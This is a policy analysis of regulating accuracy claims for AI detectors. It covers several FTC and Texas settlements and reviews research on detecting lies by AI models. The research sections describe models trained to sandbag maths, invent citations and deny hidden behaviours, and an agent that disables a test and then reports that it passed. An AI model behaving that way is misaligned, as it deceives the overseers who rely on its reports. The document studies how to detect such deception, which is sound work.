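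Evidence counts as competent and reliable if qualified people produced and evaluated it objectively and their profession generally accepts that such evidence yields accurate results. The FTC set no minimum accuracy, sample size or false alarm rate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. The requirement of general acceptance would be hard to apply to deception detectors, because researchers have no generally accepted method of showing that a model is lying. A strict reading would stop a seller from advertising any detection rate for real deception, while a loose reading would let each seller choose whichever test suited it.

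The clause on records is more concrete. For any evidence behind a claim, Workado must keep:

- the test protocols, with the reasons for its choice of methods and metrics
- the data it used for testing
- the sources of those data and the share of examples in each class
- a description of how it processed the test data, and whether it processed the training data differently
- a record of what it did to keep training examples out of the test set
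- its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong verdicts

The company must also keep any test, complaint or other evidence that casts doubt on a claim for five years after it last makes the claim. A regulator could send this list almost unchanged to the seller of a deception detector as a first request for documents. A company in Workado's position would have struggled to explain why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy.

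The order also required Workado to email every subscriber it could identify within 180 days, in wording supplied by the FTC. The email said that the company had claimed 98% accuracy and that, according to the FTC, it had no proof. It offered no refund and did not mention the 74.5% or the 53.2%, so it did not tell customers how often the detector was wrong.

Workado must send the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year and again in each of the next three years. FTC staff can demand records with ten days' notice and can pose as customers. Workado paid nothing for the original claim, but each violation of the order, which lasts 20 years, could cost it up to $53,088.

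The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), published in the Federal Register, describes a duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. Neither the April draft of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final version includes this duty, although the definitions in both still refer to a provision on a "Public Statement". The FTC presumably removed the clause late in the drafting. As a result, Workado has to show its evidence to the FTC on request but not to customers.

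Two campaign groups asked the FTC for tougher terms. EPIC (2025), which had earlier complained about HireVue, wanted the FTC to forbid Workado from making any marketing claim about its AI without independent verification, because ordinary customers cannot test such claims themselves. It also wanted the FTC to call the conduct unfair as well as deceptive. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined all the requests, replying that a company's evidence may include independent testing and that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct.

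The FTC's answer is reasonable for a $49 subscription, since outside testing might cost more than the product earns. It is less convincing for a detector that a bank relies on to supervise its AI agents. The current order also still lets the company choose which tests to rely on, even though it picked the wrong test result before.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through security scanners to stadiums, hospitals and schools. When the FTC filed its complaint in November 2024, more than 800 American schools had Evolv's Express scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

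In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv had promised that its scanners would catch weapons and ignore laptops and water bottles. A seller that makes both claims needs evidence that its product can do both at the same sensitivity setting.

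*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that a second count concerned the testing. Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the FTC, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page report but withheld a 52-page one. The longer report showed that the scanner had missed two very small handguns and caught only 58% of knives.

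This count is a useful precedent because it doesn't depend on the product's accuracy. A detector company that paid for a test, edited the results and called the tester independent would be deceiving its customers even if the published rate were right.

Evolv settled, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. On 5 December 2024, a federal magistrate judge signed the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection accuracy, false alarm rates, comparisons with metal detectors or test results, among other things. It applies to all of Evolv's products and to claims implied by a product's name. Workado's order is narrower. It covers only detectors of AI-generated content, so it would not apply if Workado began selling an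 AI lie detector.

The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, which typically ran for several years. A school qualified if it had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless it had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after it began using them. The FTC presumably thought the excluded schools had been better able to judge the scanners. A school that cancelled owed nothing further, but it did not get back what it had already paid.

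Even this limited remedy, a right for schools to cancel their contracts, divided the commissioners. The Supreme Court had unanimously ruled in 2021 that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, under which the FTC sued Evolv, allows courts to grant injunctions but not to order refunds. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the rest of the settlement but argued that a right to cancel rewrites contracts and amounts to a refund of future payments. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, thought the remedy was lawful but at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. He reasoned that Evolv would continue the deception by enforcing contracts it had won by misleading schools, so a court could order it to stop. He would not have supported refunds, because they would compensate for the past.

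Evolv maintained in a statement on the settlement, carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, that the FTC had challenged only how it described its products in past marketing, not their "core efficacy". However, the FTC had alleged that the scanners missed weapons. No court had ruled on that allegation, so Evolv could keep disputing it.

### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

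IntelliVision sells facial recognition software for home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC challenged four of its claims: that the software was among the most accurate on the market, that it had no racial or gender bias, that the company had trained it on millions of faces, and that nobody could fool it with a photograph or video.

The evidence differed from claim to claim. The FTC could check the ranking against public tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. Ferguson (2024) wrote in another concurring statement that the software was not among the hundred best algorithms the laboratory had tested. For the training data, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. For the claims about bias and photographs, the FTC alleged only that the company lacked adequate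 evidence.

The FTC issued its final order against IntelliVision in January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The order forbids the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, performance for different groups of people, or ability to recognise a fake. The company must rely on competent and reliable testing for claims about effectiveness or lack of bias. Workado's order also accepts other evidence, such as analyses and studies. The FTC's announcement mentioned no payment.

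The public test made the ranking claim easy to check. Where no such test exists, a regulator would find it harder to disprove a company's claim that its deception detector is the most accurate on the market, and would have to argue instead that no head-to-head comparison supports the claim.

### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses AI to summarise hospital patients' records for their doctors. At least four major Texas hospitals supplied it with patient data in real time. According to The National Law Review, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000.

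The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's consumer protection law and concluded in 2024 that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had stated its rate correctly, using a classification of errors by severity, and that the industry had no standard classification.

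The company's last point is fair, but it also shows why the number could mislead. A rate that counts only severe errors can be very low even if minor errors are common, and a hospital cannot interpret it without knowing what counts as severe. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would also need to have checked about 300,000 outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

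Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a form of settlement under Texas law. If the company advertises a metric, it must either clearly explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. It must also give customers documentation on the product's training data, intended use, known or foreseeable risks, and misuses that could make errors more likely.

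Letting companies either explain their method or have it audited suits a field without agreed measures. A small company can avoid the cost of an audit by disclosing its method, and a company that wants to keep its method private can have an auditor check it. But a metric can be explained and still be a bad one, and a busy buyer may look only at the number.

Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The assurance runs for five years, but Pieces said the state could release it after one. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, failure to comply with the assurance is prima facie evidence of a consumer protection violation, which a court would presume unless the company showed otherwise.

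### The lack of cases on lie detector advertising

Advertising for lie detectors offers little precedent. Two law firms' reviews of recent enforcement, Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) and Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), mention no case over polygraphs, voice stress analysers or AI lie detection. Both concentrate on AI claims since 2024, so they do not rule out an older case.

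Governments have mostly restricted lie detectors, as the 1988 Act did, or declined to buy them, as Britain did with voice analysis. The lawsuit that quoted HireVue's marketing was against an employer rather than HireVue. None of these actions required a seller to prove a detection rate.

In the first case over an AI deception detector, the seller could dispute whether the model in a test was lying at all. The other settlements avoided this kind of dispute, since a tester of Workado's software knows who wrote each passage and a tester of Evolv's scanners knows who is carrying a knife. A regulator could avoid much of the argument by alleging that the seller lacked substantiation for its claims.

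### Limits of case-by-case enforcement

All four regulators' actions came after the product was on sale, sometimes long after. Workado's advertisements ran from about November 2022 to June 2024. The order became final in August 2025, a year after the company stopped offering the paid subscription, and some subscribers may not have received the email until February 2026. A student whose essay the detector wrongly flagged in 2023 would have learned of the settlement too late to use it in an appeal.

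The lack of financial penalties also weakens deterrence. A company can make an unsupported claim for a year or two, and if the FTC objects, it may only have to stop. The FTC can do much more in other AI cases. Its action against Click Profit, which promised customers thousands of dollars a month from online shops run by AI, led to judgments of over $20 million against the founders, Benesch reported. Workado's order does carry penalties for future violations, but only if the FTC notices them.

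Settlements also leave the standard of proof undecided. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge considered whether the students' tests could have supported a more modest claim, such as 74% accuracy on general text. A company accused of a similar exaggeration could argue the question again.

Each order binds only the company it names and those acting with it. A rival could advertise 98% accuracy for the same Norwegian model without violating Workado's order. The rival would still be breaking the FTC Act, but the FTC would have to open a new case. The orders have some wider influence because lawyers use them to advise other clients. Fleischaker, for example, tells companies to keep records of testing and performance data from the time they make a claim.

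This restraint lets companies bring new tools to market without asking permission, and a modest remedy is less likely to put a small seller out of business for a mistake. The FTC also presents such enforcement as good for the industry. Its consumer protection director said of Workado that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers. Both arguments are stronger for products whose faults customers soon notice than for a deception detector, because the lies it misses stay hidden.

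### Why the FTC reversed its Rytr order

In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials, over the dissents of Ferguson and Holyoak. It set the ban aside on 22 December 2025. This was its first action under the government's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The FTC originally alleged that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the service was unfair. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency concluded that its complaint supported neither allegation. A supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it writes misleading marketing for them, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint showed none of these.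 Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC never alleged that anyone published them.

The unfairness allegation failed because the FTC had not shown that the service was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any injury outweighed the benefits. People could use the tool honestly, for instance to draft a genuine review. The FTC reasoned that the order burdened AI innovation without protecting anyone, because it corrected no violation.

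The reversal does little to protect a company that exaggerates what its detector can do. The same document states that action will continue against companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, and cites the FTC's order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The Rytr and Workado orders differ in their remedy, since Rytr's banned a service while Workado's lets the company keep selling its detector as long as it can support its claims.

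The reversal also shows that a 20-year order may not last 20 years. The FTC can reopen an order when it decides that the public interest requires doing so, and a company that wants its order lifted is unlikely to object.

### A draft order for a detector sold as "99% accurate"

Plumbline, an invented company, sells banks and hospitals a transcript judge that it advertises as "99% accurate" at catching AI deception. Its only test used lies that one model was instructed to tell. Plumbline edited the tester's report but calls the test independent. A consent order could contain the following clauses, most of them adapted from the four settlements.

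1. *This order covers any product that detects, or purports to detect, deception or misalignment in an AI system.* Workado's order has the same structure but covers AI-generated content. The word "purports" prevents Plumbline from escaping the order by arguing that its product does not really detect deception.

2. *Plumbline may not make any claim, including through a product's name, about detection rates, false alarm rates or comparisons with other products, unless the claim is not misleading and Plumbline has competent and reliable evidence for it each time it makes the claim.* The subjects and the reference to names come from Evolv's order. The duty to have evidence every time comes from Workado's.

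3. *The evidence must include tests of the version on sale, on AI models and tasks like those for which Plumbline advertises the product.* IntelliVision must rely on testing, and Workado must keep evidence that its test data suit the expected uses. This clause goes further by making a suitable test a condition of the claim.

4. *Plumbline may not describe a test as independent if it helped to design the test or edit the results.* This follows the second count against Evolv. Evolv's order is more general and requires evidence for any claim about testing.

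5. *Beside any performance figure, Plumbline must explain what the figure measures and how it was calculated, or else publish only figures consistent with an independent auditor's findings.* Texas gave Pieces this choice. If Plumbline chose to explain, it would have to tell buyers that the 99% came from instructed lies.

6. *Plumbline must keep its test protocols, data and analysis, its reasons for choosing the test data, and any evidence that contradicts its claims.* Workado's order supplies the whole clause.

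7. *Plumbline must email all its customers about this order, state the detection and false alarm rates that its evidence supports, and let them cancel within 60 days without owing later fees.* The email comes from Workado's order and the right to cancel from Evolv's, though Holyoak's objection to that right would apply here too. Stating the rates is new, since Workado's email left them out.

8. *Plumbline must submit sworn reports after one year and annually for three more years, and produce records within ten days of a request. This order lasts 20 years.* These are Workado's terms.

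The draft does not ban the detector, because a ban would invite the objections that led the FTC to release Rytr. It also requires no payment, and none of the four settlements offers a precedent for one.

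## Judging whether a detector was tested on real deception

The students who tested Workado's model knew who had written each passage, but a tester of an AI deception detector must first establish what the AI system believed. Any figure for how well the detector catches lies depends on how the tester established this.

### How researchers label a lie

Researchers often ask a model a neutral question, then ask it again with an added reason to lie, such as an instruction, a threat or a role to play. If the two answers contradict each other, the researchers count the second as a lie.

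Many labels in Liars' Bench, a public test collection that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, are based on comparisons of this kind. The collection contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, sorted into seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). In the dataset of instructed lies, an answer is labelled a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

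Other datasets give the model a motive to lie instead of an order to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one in which the model is asked a multiple-choice question about biology or computer security in a context that suggests the user means harm. If its answer differs from the one it gave in an earlier conversation, the researchers label the new answer a lie. All these labels assume that the model's belief did not change between conversations.

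### When a false answer may not be a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this assumption often fails. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. In their view, many of the cases researchers use to test detectors have a simpler explanation than strategic deception.

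Some behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. They see a similar habit in a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, since the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A detector that catches such habits might miss a planned deception, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

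Tests can also count role-play as deception. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions in which it snapped to attention and kept its face blank, then gave its word that all the documents were secure. MASK would label that reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines is not lying. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely did so for prompts from real businesses. Regulators may well encounter MASK, since xAI used it in a draft risk management framework in 2025.

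A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it then said it was Qwen. This counts as a lie under the usual method, because Gemini answers differently without the prompt. But when they told it to stop role-playing, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen, although the same request almost always made it drop a MASK character. When they had instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it easily dropped the claim. They concluded that the plain prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself, so its answer was an honest mistake.

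Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. A tester could look for any statement the model knows to be false, deceptive or not. Examples would be easier to find, but the tester would still have to show what the model knew. A tester could instead use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it will deceive. These are clearly labeled, but they leave out deception that the model does not mention in its reasoning. A tester could also train a belief into the model, but would then have to show that the training worked. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. A coding agent that disables a test and then reports that the test passed leaves better evidence than a chatbot that gives two different answers to the same question.

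They argue that nobody can yet show that a detector trained on simple lies works on strategic ones. They accept that such a detector might work, and they do not consider the problem insoluble.

A regulator may sometimes be able to avoid the question of what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, even when it is playing a character. They reason that users see the same falsehood either way. This definition makes sense for a product meant to protect users from false statements. But a seller who uses it should tell buyers, because they would not expect "detects deception" to include a model that plays a flat-earther on request.

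### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

For the UK AI Security Institute's study, Cooney and colleagues built new test models to address the problem of belief, and compared four detectors. The first was a transcript judge that read the subject model's answer and written reasoning, but not the model's instructions. The second was the activation probe described in the first section, which learns from honest and dishonest instructions. The third asked the model "did you lie?" and read its activations as it replied. The fourth was the method that asks unrelated yes/no questions.

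The researchers first tested the detectors on 31 models they had told to lie. The models had between 2 billion and about 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and half of the lying prompts told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging for sellers because their customers increasingly use such models.

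It is easy to make a model lie by instructing it to, but buyers worry more about a model that has learned to lie without being asked. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One team had acknowledged that its models, trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

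Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics, but only when the question is in English. Another invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. Each model discusses its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

To check that the models held the beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some of the models unfamiliar tasks that a real belief should affect, such as translating a sentence whose grammar depends on the user's gender. Models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. These rates are well short of proof, but they are better evidence than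 was available for most earlier test models.

The three detectors that did not read the reasoning did far worse on these models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
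| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies are medians. The researchers trained each detector separately for each model, which is more help than the detectors might get in a customer's system. The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, was so poorly suited to these lies that the probe was almost useless.

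To find out why the detectors failed, the researchers instructed an untrained model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The first probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that the training made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

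The transcript judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the design favoured it because the researchers had kept only the lies that showed in the written reasoning, which the judge reads. Studies that counted only confessed crimes made the polygraph look more accurate than it was in a similar way. The judge also did badly on some models that do not write out their reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, an older model of that kind, it scored 0.53 even for instructed lies, presumably because the judge could not tell from a wrong trivia answer whether the model knew the right one.

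A test on real deception can include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect, because a researcher must detect each lie by some means other than the product being tested to prove that the model holds a belief it denies. This biases the test, so it doesn't directly measure how well the product would detect other lies.

These models also may not closely resemble models that deceive in real use. The researchers trained them on examples of a model following written instructions to deceive, and used only two closely related base models. A model that learned to lie by accident during ordinary training might be easier or harder to detect.

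### What the weak and strong hopes require of a test

Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, which helps in deciding how much of this evidence a seller needs. The weak hope is that the detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several. A tester can then judge it by whether it helps to catch harmful acts, without proving what the model believed. If the detector is meant to support confident statements about beliefs, which is the strong hope, the tester must show that the model held those beliefs.

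The strong hope would be very valuable if achieved, because a single dangerous action may be a mistake that will not recur, whereas evidence that the model also had a hidden goal would suggest that it will try again. But on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, the best detector of its type that did not read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, and that was for lies the model had been instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues consider this too low for confident claims about what a model believes.

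A test on harmful or misleading actions can support a seller's claim that a monitor "helps reviewers find sessions worth reading." No published test comes close to supporting the stronger claim that a monitor "knows when your AI is lying."

### How a threshold error raised a detection rate

Even with good labels, a small choice in the calculation can change the result. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the 2025 paper that introduced the first probe in the table, reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reach that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code.

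The paper's method sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses have an average score above it. The code instead took the threshold from the pooled scores of all the individual tokens. After this was corrected, the detection rate on a set of role-play cases fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Nothing suggests bad faith, and the original researchers had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable. Others could find the error because the code was public. A company that publishes only a percentage could make the same mistake for years without anyone noticing, so a regulator should ask for the threshold calculation as well as the result.

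### How often the labels are wrong

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August, shows how much the labels can change. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Some models denied abilities they had, some agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, and some made up reasons for their answers. The researchers first labelled lies by signs such as a changed answer, then asked GPT-5 to review the cases with full information about each one.

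About a quarter of the labels changed, rising to 46% for cases in which a model seemed to favour its own earlier work. Many of the supposed lies were probably random variation, since a model that is unsure may change its answer whichever answer the user favours. The researchers also had a person check GPT-5's verdicts, but on only ten examples in most categories, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%. They write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

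Other studies have also found problems with deception labels. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AI judge label the same 200 answers under two differently worded sets of instructions. The judge marked 57.5% as deceptive under one wording and 74.0% under the other. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the answer key for one Liars' Bench dataset. The model's results conflicted with the key on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the key is wrong, an answer labelled as a lie may be correct.

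Asking the model to confess does not solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose 25 of 100 answers labelled as lies are really honest. A perfect detector would flag only the other 75, so its reported detection rate would be 75%. A detector that had learned to imitate the labeller, including its mistakes, could score close to 100%. The risk of an inflated score is greater when the seller uses one AI model to label the cases and a similar one to detect the lies.

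### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and kept the other half for testing. On the kinds used in training, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the new kinds, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 as training continued, barely better than asking the model without any special training. A seller that tested only on familiar kinds of lie could truthfully publish the 0.95, but a customer whose agents lied in other ways would get a much weaker product.

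Whether training on one kind of deception helped the detector catch another seemed to depend on their surface similarity. Training on one false denial of ability helped the detector catch models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to be incapable. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

The same study provides the strongest evidence for transcript judges. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with only a written prompt. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. However, one of the prompts used much the same definitions of lying as the GPT-5 judge that had produced the labels, so part of the high score may be agreement between the two models. Still, Cooney and colleagues also found that a large model reading transcripts was the strongest of their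 four detectors, so sellers of such judges currently have better evidence than sellers of probes.

Liars' Bench contains lies that a transcript judge cannot catch. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown elsewhere it can answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama 3.3 70B consisted of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The judge was the best detector on Liars' Bench overall, but it failed on this dataset.

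A probe could in principle do better here, because it reads the model's activations as well as its words. Al Zami and colleagues built one by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer. On the identical replies, it reached an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for another model, Mistral. But a random direction through the activations could reach 0.73 and 0.76 by chance, and on a third model, Gemma, the method did no better than random directions.

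Probes of the older type do worse, with balanced accuracy near chance on most Liars' Bench datasets. At one layer of Llama, a probe ranked the denials of knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. Al Zami and colleagues then tested six detectors more strictly, allowing each to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

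They also tested their own method on data from an outside competition, fixing the procedure before they looked at the test cases. The method had averaged an AUROC of 0.906 on Llama's Liars' Bench datasets, but it averaged only 0.657 on eight competition datasets from other models, which would have placed it 16th of 30. Buyers most need this kind of result, but companies rarely advertise it.

### What a detector may have learned instead

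A detector can score well by learning something that merely accompanies the lies in its test set. In the hardest Liars' Bench dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a rule that flags every denial would reach an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. The same rule would wrongly flag every model that honestly said it did not know.

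Von Klinski and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in eight earlier probes. They had three models answer factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes distinguished true answers from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers followed character prompts and all the true ones followed ordinary prompts, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting which kind of prompt was used.

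The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. The score of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, so both now tended to rank true answers as more dishonest than false ones. Two other probes hardly changed. A detector that recognised falsehood should not have reversed its rankings, even if a seller could object that the test is artificial because the model would not normally give a true answer while playing a flat-earther.

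Another of their tests explains part of the failure. They asked a model to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because it followed the formatting instruction. Obedience and honesty usually go together in training data, and the probes had learned to detect obedience instead of honesty.

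In the same study, Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a simple new probe on examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama when both answers followed the same character prompt, and it never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models. Better training data can evidently improve a detector. The researchers warn that their probe may still depend on shortcuts they have not thought of. Accuracy may also fall when a developer uses a detector's output to train a model.

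Research on human lying suggests that these difficulties may last. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on software that looks for lies in what people write or say. The pooled accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods based on large language models did slightly worse than much simpler ones.

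Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. In many more, researchers told people to lie or be truthful and trusted them to comply, which seems to have raised accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fakes from paid online workers. Software can learn to tell those two sources apart without learning anything about lying. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on independent data, where accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower.

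The review excluded lies by AI models, so its 74.4% figure is not direct evidence about them. Testers of AI have an advantage over psychologists because they can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times, changing one word of the prompt each time. If they use this advantage, they should eventually be able to get better ground truth than researchers have managed with people.

### Questions for a test report

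A regulator can ask the following questions of any seller that uses a test report to support a claim about detecting deception. A failing answer shows that the test cannot support the claim, not that the product is worthless, and the seller may still be able to make a narrower claim. The questions about belief apply only to sellers that claim to detect lies or hidden intentions. A seller that claims to catch deleted files or unauthorised messages only needs to show that those events happened.

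| Question | An answer that fails |
|---|---|
| How do you know the model believed its answer was false? | "The answer was wrong," or "we told it to lie," with no evidence that the model knew the right answer |
| Could role-play or the prompt have changed what the model believed? | The seller recorded the belief in a different conversation and never checked whether it carried over |
| Who labelled the cases, and how often did a second labeller disagree? | One AI model labelled everything, and people checked few or none of the labels |
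| Did the way you chose the cases favour your detector? | The product reads written reasoning, and the test includes only lies that appear in written reasoning |
| What else differed between the lies and the honest answers? | All the lies followed one type of prompt and all the honest answers another, or a simple rule about wording scores nearly as well |
| How did the detector do on kinds of lie that you kept out of its training? | The seller kept none out, or gives only an average that hides the worst result |
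| How did you set the threshold, and do customers use the same one? | The seller gives only an AUROC, chose the threshold after seeing the test results, or cannot produce the calculation |
| Which models did you test, and what were they doing? | The seller tested one older model on trivia questions and sells the product for supervising agents |
| Did the test include lies that nobody had told the model to tell? | "No," from a seller that advertises the detection of scheming or hidden goals |

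## Turning an accuracy figure into expected errors

Even if a seller answers all of those questions well, most of the alarms a buyer receives could be false. The number of errors depends on the base rate of deception as well as the detection and false alarm rates, and a regulator can estimate it with simple arithmetic.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In its 2003 polygraph report, the National Research Council imagined the government testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, using a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90. That is better than the Council expected of any real polygraph. The government could set a low threshold to catch most of the spies, or a high one to accuse few loyal employees.

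| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the low threshold, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the high threshold, 2 of the 41 who fail are spies, but the other eight spies keep their jobs. The test at the high threshold is still right about 9,953 people, or 99.5%. If the government passed everyone without a test, it would be right about 9,990 people.

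The same polygraph gives more reliable positive results in a criminal investigation, where guilt is far more common. The National Research Council calculated its results, at the low threshold and with the same accuracy, for 10,000 hypothetical suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 who failed, 4,000 (83%) were guilty. When the Council varied the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of false alarms per spy caught.

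### One million transcripts

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are correct the positive predictive value. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

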